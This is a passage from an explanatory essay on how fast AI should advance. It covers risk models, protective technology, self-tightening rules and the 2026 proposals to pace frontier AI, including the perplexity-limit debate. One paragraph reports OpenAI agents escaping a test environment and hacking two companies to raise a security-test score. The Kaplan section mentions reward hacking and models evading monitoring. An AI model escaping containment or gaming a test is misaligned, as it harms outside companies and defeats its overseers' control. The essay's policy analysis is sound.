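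So the answer depends heavily on a number that economists can measure only roughly. Under the second assumption, even infinite consumption would justify taking a single risk of extinction of at most one in seven. Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI also cures diseases and lengthens their lives, since early death and extinction are the same kind of loss to someone alive now. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary that extends his model, considers pausing AI before using it, and its corrected calculations favour a pause in some cases.

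### One dangerous stage at four speeds

An example with invented risks shows why these models can lead to different conclusions. Capability must grow tenfold to get through a dangerous stage, and at 2% growth the risk of catastrophe is 0.2% a year. The last three columns give the chance of surviving the whole stage.

| Growth rate | Years in the stage | Yearly risk stays constant | Yearly risk proportional to growth | Yearly risk rises with the square of growth |
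|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 63% | 79% | 89% |
| 2% | 115 | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| 4% | 58 | 89% | 79% | 63% |
| doubling every year | 3.3 | 99% | 79% | 0.03% |

If the yearly risk comes from the technology itself, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first argument, getting through the stage quickly is safer. If the risk comes from moving too fast to notice mistakes, the yearly risk may rise more than in proportion to speed, in which case slowing down is safer. If it rises exactly in proportion, speed doesn't change the total risk.

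Real risk probably comes from both sources. If half of the 0.2% is constant and half rises with the square of growth, survival is 79% at 2% growth but 75% at either 1% or 4%. The safest speed is then 2%, and people who call for faster or slower growth are claiming that the world is below or above that speed.

Jones would also ask whether the stage is worth entering. If a tenfold rise in capability makes people ten times richer, a 79% chance of survival is acceptable under his first assumption about well-being but not under his second.

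Nobody has measured how risk changes with speed, but the limit on reaction delay gives some reason to expect a steep rise once growth is too fast for institutions to correct mistakes. That makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case more convincing for an economy growing at 2% or 3% than for AI that improves several-fold in a year. Either way, their case is compatible with Acemoglu and Lensman's advice, because a society can do research quickly and adopt the results slowly.

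Speeding up institutions can shrink the share of capability they cannot handle without prolonging the danger. In the catch-up model, institutions with an adjustment time τ of 20 years cannot handle 38% of capability when it grows 3% a year. Halving either τ or the growth rate reduces that share to 23%. But halving the growth rate also doubles the time in danger, because capability then takes 154 years to rise tenfold instead of 77.

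### Protective technology first

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means speeding up technologies that protect people and delaying those that endanger them. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and the defence against it in 15, leaving people exposed for five years. Slowing all research to half speed would move the dates to 20 and 30 years and double the exposure, while developing the defence five years sooner would remove it.

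*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes two growth models in which inventors can work on either ordinary or safety technology. In both, a richer society shifts towards safety. In a 2025 paper that he drew on for the lecture *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones used the COVID-19 pandemic to estimate how much it is worth spending to reduce the risk from AI. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's output during the pandemic to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Anyone who thinks the risk from AI is at least that large should be willing to spend a comparable amount, provided that the spending reduces the risk.

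Protective technology needs no treaty and works well even against rivals who refuse to cooperate. A vaccine protects people no matter who made the virus, and secure software resists any attacker. But the benefits go to everyone, so private companies invest too little in it, and some hazards have no good defence. Satellites, for example, can dodge tracked debris but cannot be armoured against a large piece.

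It can also be hard to tell defence from attack. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, disclosed on 30 November 2026 that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so defenders have time to respond. If it had been practical, whoever learned of it first could have used it to repair the standards or to read other people's messages.

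### Rules that tighten by themselves

A government can also decide in advance what will happen when a measurement passes a set threshold. The slow work of making rules is then done before the problem arises, as with the trading halts that exchanges introduced after the 2010 crash.

Switzerland has used such a rule for climate policy. Its levy on heating fuels began in 2008 at 12 francs per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the law provided for increases whenever emissions missed their targets. By 2022 the levy had reached 120 francs without a new vote on each step. That was the legal maximum, and in 2021 voters had rejected a law that would have raised the maximum to 210. An automatic rule can save time, but only within limits that people have already accepted.

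Choosing what to measure is harder when a technology changes quickly. California's 2025 law on AI safety covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, on the theory that models trained with more computing are more dangerous. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on Anthropic's figures, the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that. Better methods had reduced the computing needed to train powerful models, but the law's threshold had not changed.

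A threshold binds only those under the authority of whoever sets it, and nobody has authority over every AI laboratory. Whoever defines the measurement holds most of the power, and that is a technical task that few voters will follow and that the regulated companies understand best.

### Governments that use AI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-speaking tree. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build their capacity now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about AI, because they risk acting too early with poor information or too late to have much effect. AI might help with both problems if officials used it to read evidence, draft rules and monitor compliance.

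Some governments have started using AI to speed up their own work. In May 2025 the British government reported that an AI tool had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures and found nearly the same themes as officials had. It estimated that such tools could save 75,000 days of work a year. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that AI would help write its laws, and said it expected this to make lawmaking 70% faster.

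Reading and drafting are only part of the delay, though. An average American workplace safety standard takes seven years. If reading and drafting accounted for half of that time and AI eliminated that half, the standard would still take three and a half years. By the delay threshold, that is fast enough for a problem that grows by 15% a year but far too slow for one that doubles every year. The rest of the time goes to bargaining, hearings and lawsuits, in which people settle whose interests count. Opponents of a rule can also use AI. Even before chatbots could write convincing letters, nearly 18 million of the 22 million public comments that the FCC received on internet regulation in 2017 were fake.

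A government can adopt these tools whether or not its rivals do, but the risks are domestic. Officials who cannot check a machine's reasoning face the problem Wiener described, and a government that depends on a few companies for its analysis will find it hard to regulate them. Speeding up government also gives more power to whoever controls it, unless courts, legislatures and journalists speed up too.

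### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a security test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to create the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools were for use if a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026); the letter did not ask for an immediate one.

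By September Amodei thought it had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower improvement in AI's capabilities so that work on safety could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements:

- developers must assess the risks of their models
- outsiders test the models and audit the developers
- independent evaluators work inside the companies, with access like an employee's
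- speed limits prevent AI from improving itself without human control
- the government can govern the overall pace of frontier AI.

The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes a speed limit that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using its latest model to develop the next one, and says the government could temporarily halt the development of a model too powerful to contain. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

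The 90-day wait could matter a good deal if AI does most of the work of improving AI. Suppose each new model doubles capability and takes four months to develop. The wait would stretch that to at most seven months, and by the delay threshold, the longest workable reaction time would rise from about six months to ten. The effect would be smaller if companies kept working with older models during the wait, as they presumably would.

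Cutting the resources for research may delay AI less than it seems to. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for when AI will reach a milestone if a company changes the share of its computing used for research. If computing doubles every year and progress is proportional to the computing used, permanently halving that share delays a milestone that was one year away to 1.6 years, and one that was five years away to just under six. The delay never exceeds one year, however distant the milestone, because a year's growth in computing offsets the cut.

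A few hours after Amodei's proposal, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman want these limits partly because they think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one whose goals match people's, if it were too far beyond their understanding.

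Such limits need a measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of an unseen text, and its log-perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives scores on OpenAI's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to stop at agreed limits until they can better understand and monitor AI. He set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to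 Set AI Safety Limits*.

Anthropic answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but pointed out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for doing tasks well, which can greatly improve it without changing the score. The Chinese report sets out his comparison, which uses a general index of capability:

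| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers would manipulate the score, and that a limit on the first stage of training would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards there can teach a model to maximize its reward instead of doing what people want. He would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

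Pachocki had acknowledged several of these weaknesses, including that reasoning can raise a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies split text into pieces differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Kaplan's examples are strong evidence against perplexity as the only limit, but they don't rule it out as one of several. Companies can calculate perplexity before they finish a model, which is an obvious advantage over tests that come afterwards.

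### Rivals who keep going

Each laboratory would rather have all of them slow down than all of them race, but each gains by racing while the others wait. Suppose two laboratories get 3 points each if both slow down and 1 each if both race, while one that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing scores higher whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point instead of 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. A large enough legal penalty changes these scores and a promise doesn't, which is why Amodei wants Congress to make the rules binding.

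Voluntary restraint has not been very effective so far. The non-profit METR found in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). AI laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen reported that no new law had followed.

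An American law would not bind China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered Amodei's first essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei would restrict exports of advanced chips to slow China while seeking its cooperation on safety. These aims partly conflict, because a government is less likely to accept limits from a country that is trying to hold it back.

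A leader can slow down without being overtaken until its lead runs out. If American companies were six months ahead and halved their speed while Chinese companies kept going at full speed, the Chinese companies would catch up after a year. Catching up would take longer if they mostly copied the leader, because they would slow down too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that fear of China is a weaker objection to a pause than Amodei suggests.

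A treaty covering both countries would need inspections. Foreign governments could detect nuclear tests in the air from far away, whereas a perplexity score comes from a company's private data. Large data centres are easier to find, but outsiders cannot tell from their size what a company is training there. The letter's request for tools to pace AI was therefore a sensible place to start.

### Who would decide

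David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. His reason, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, is that audits and assessments are fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb but makers of small custom models cannot. A $5 million audit would be 0.05% of the income of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but half the income of one that earns $10 million.

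In August, Sacks had also objected to an earlier plan for testing models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices known for long queues, and predicted that approvals would take years and let China win, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026).

The point about fixed costs is sound for a law that covers every model. A law limited to the most powerful models would spare most small companies, but it would miss small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. The point about queues applies much more to licensing than to a fixed wait of 60 to 90 days. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they negligently cause. A company seeking protection from regulation would normally ask for the opposite. Anthropic could still benefit from rules that suit its own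 methods, but judging whether the rules would work doesn't require knowing its motives.

The proposals give power to different parties. Altman and Brockman's would largely let the laboratories judge for themselves whether their safeguards were good enough. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may also face problems under competition law. Amodei's would let the government halt a model's development, a power it could abuse to punish a company it disliked or to keep the strongest AI for itself. Altman warned of this kind of danger in September, saying that one person or company might use AI to impose its views on everyone else, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

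Evaluators could limit both kinds of power, but only if they are independent of the companies they examine. METR could study Anthropic's pace because Anthropic invited it, and the company removed a lot from the published report, partly to protect trade secrets and partly to avoid showing others how to go faster. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 were similarly dependent, since the boats' owners paid their fees. Mowshowitz doubts that tests and audits will have any force unless a law specifies who judges them and what happens after a failure.
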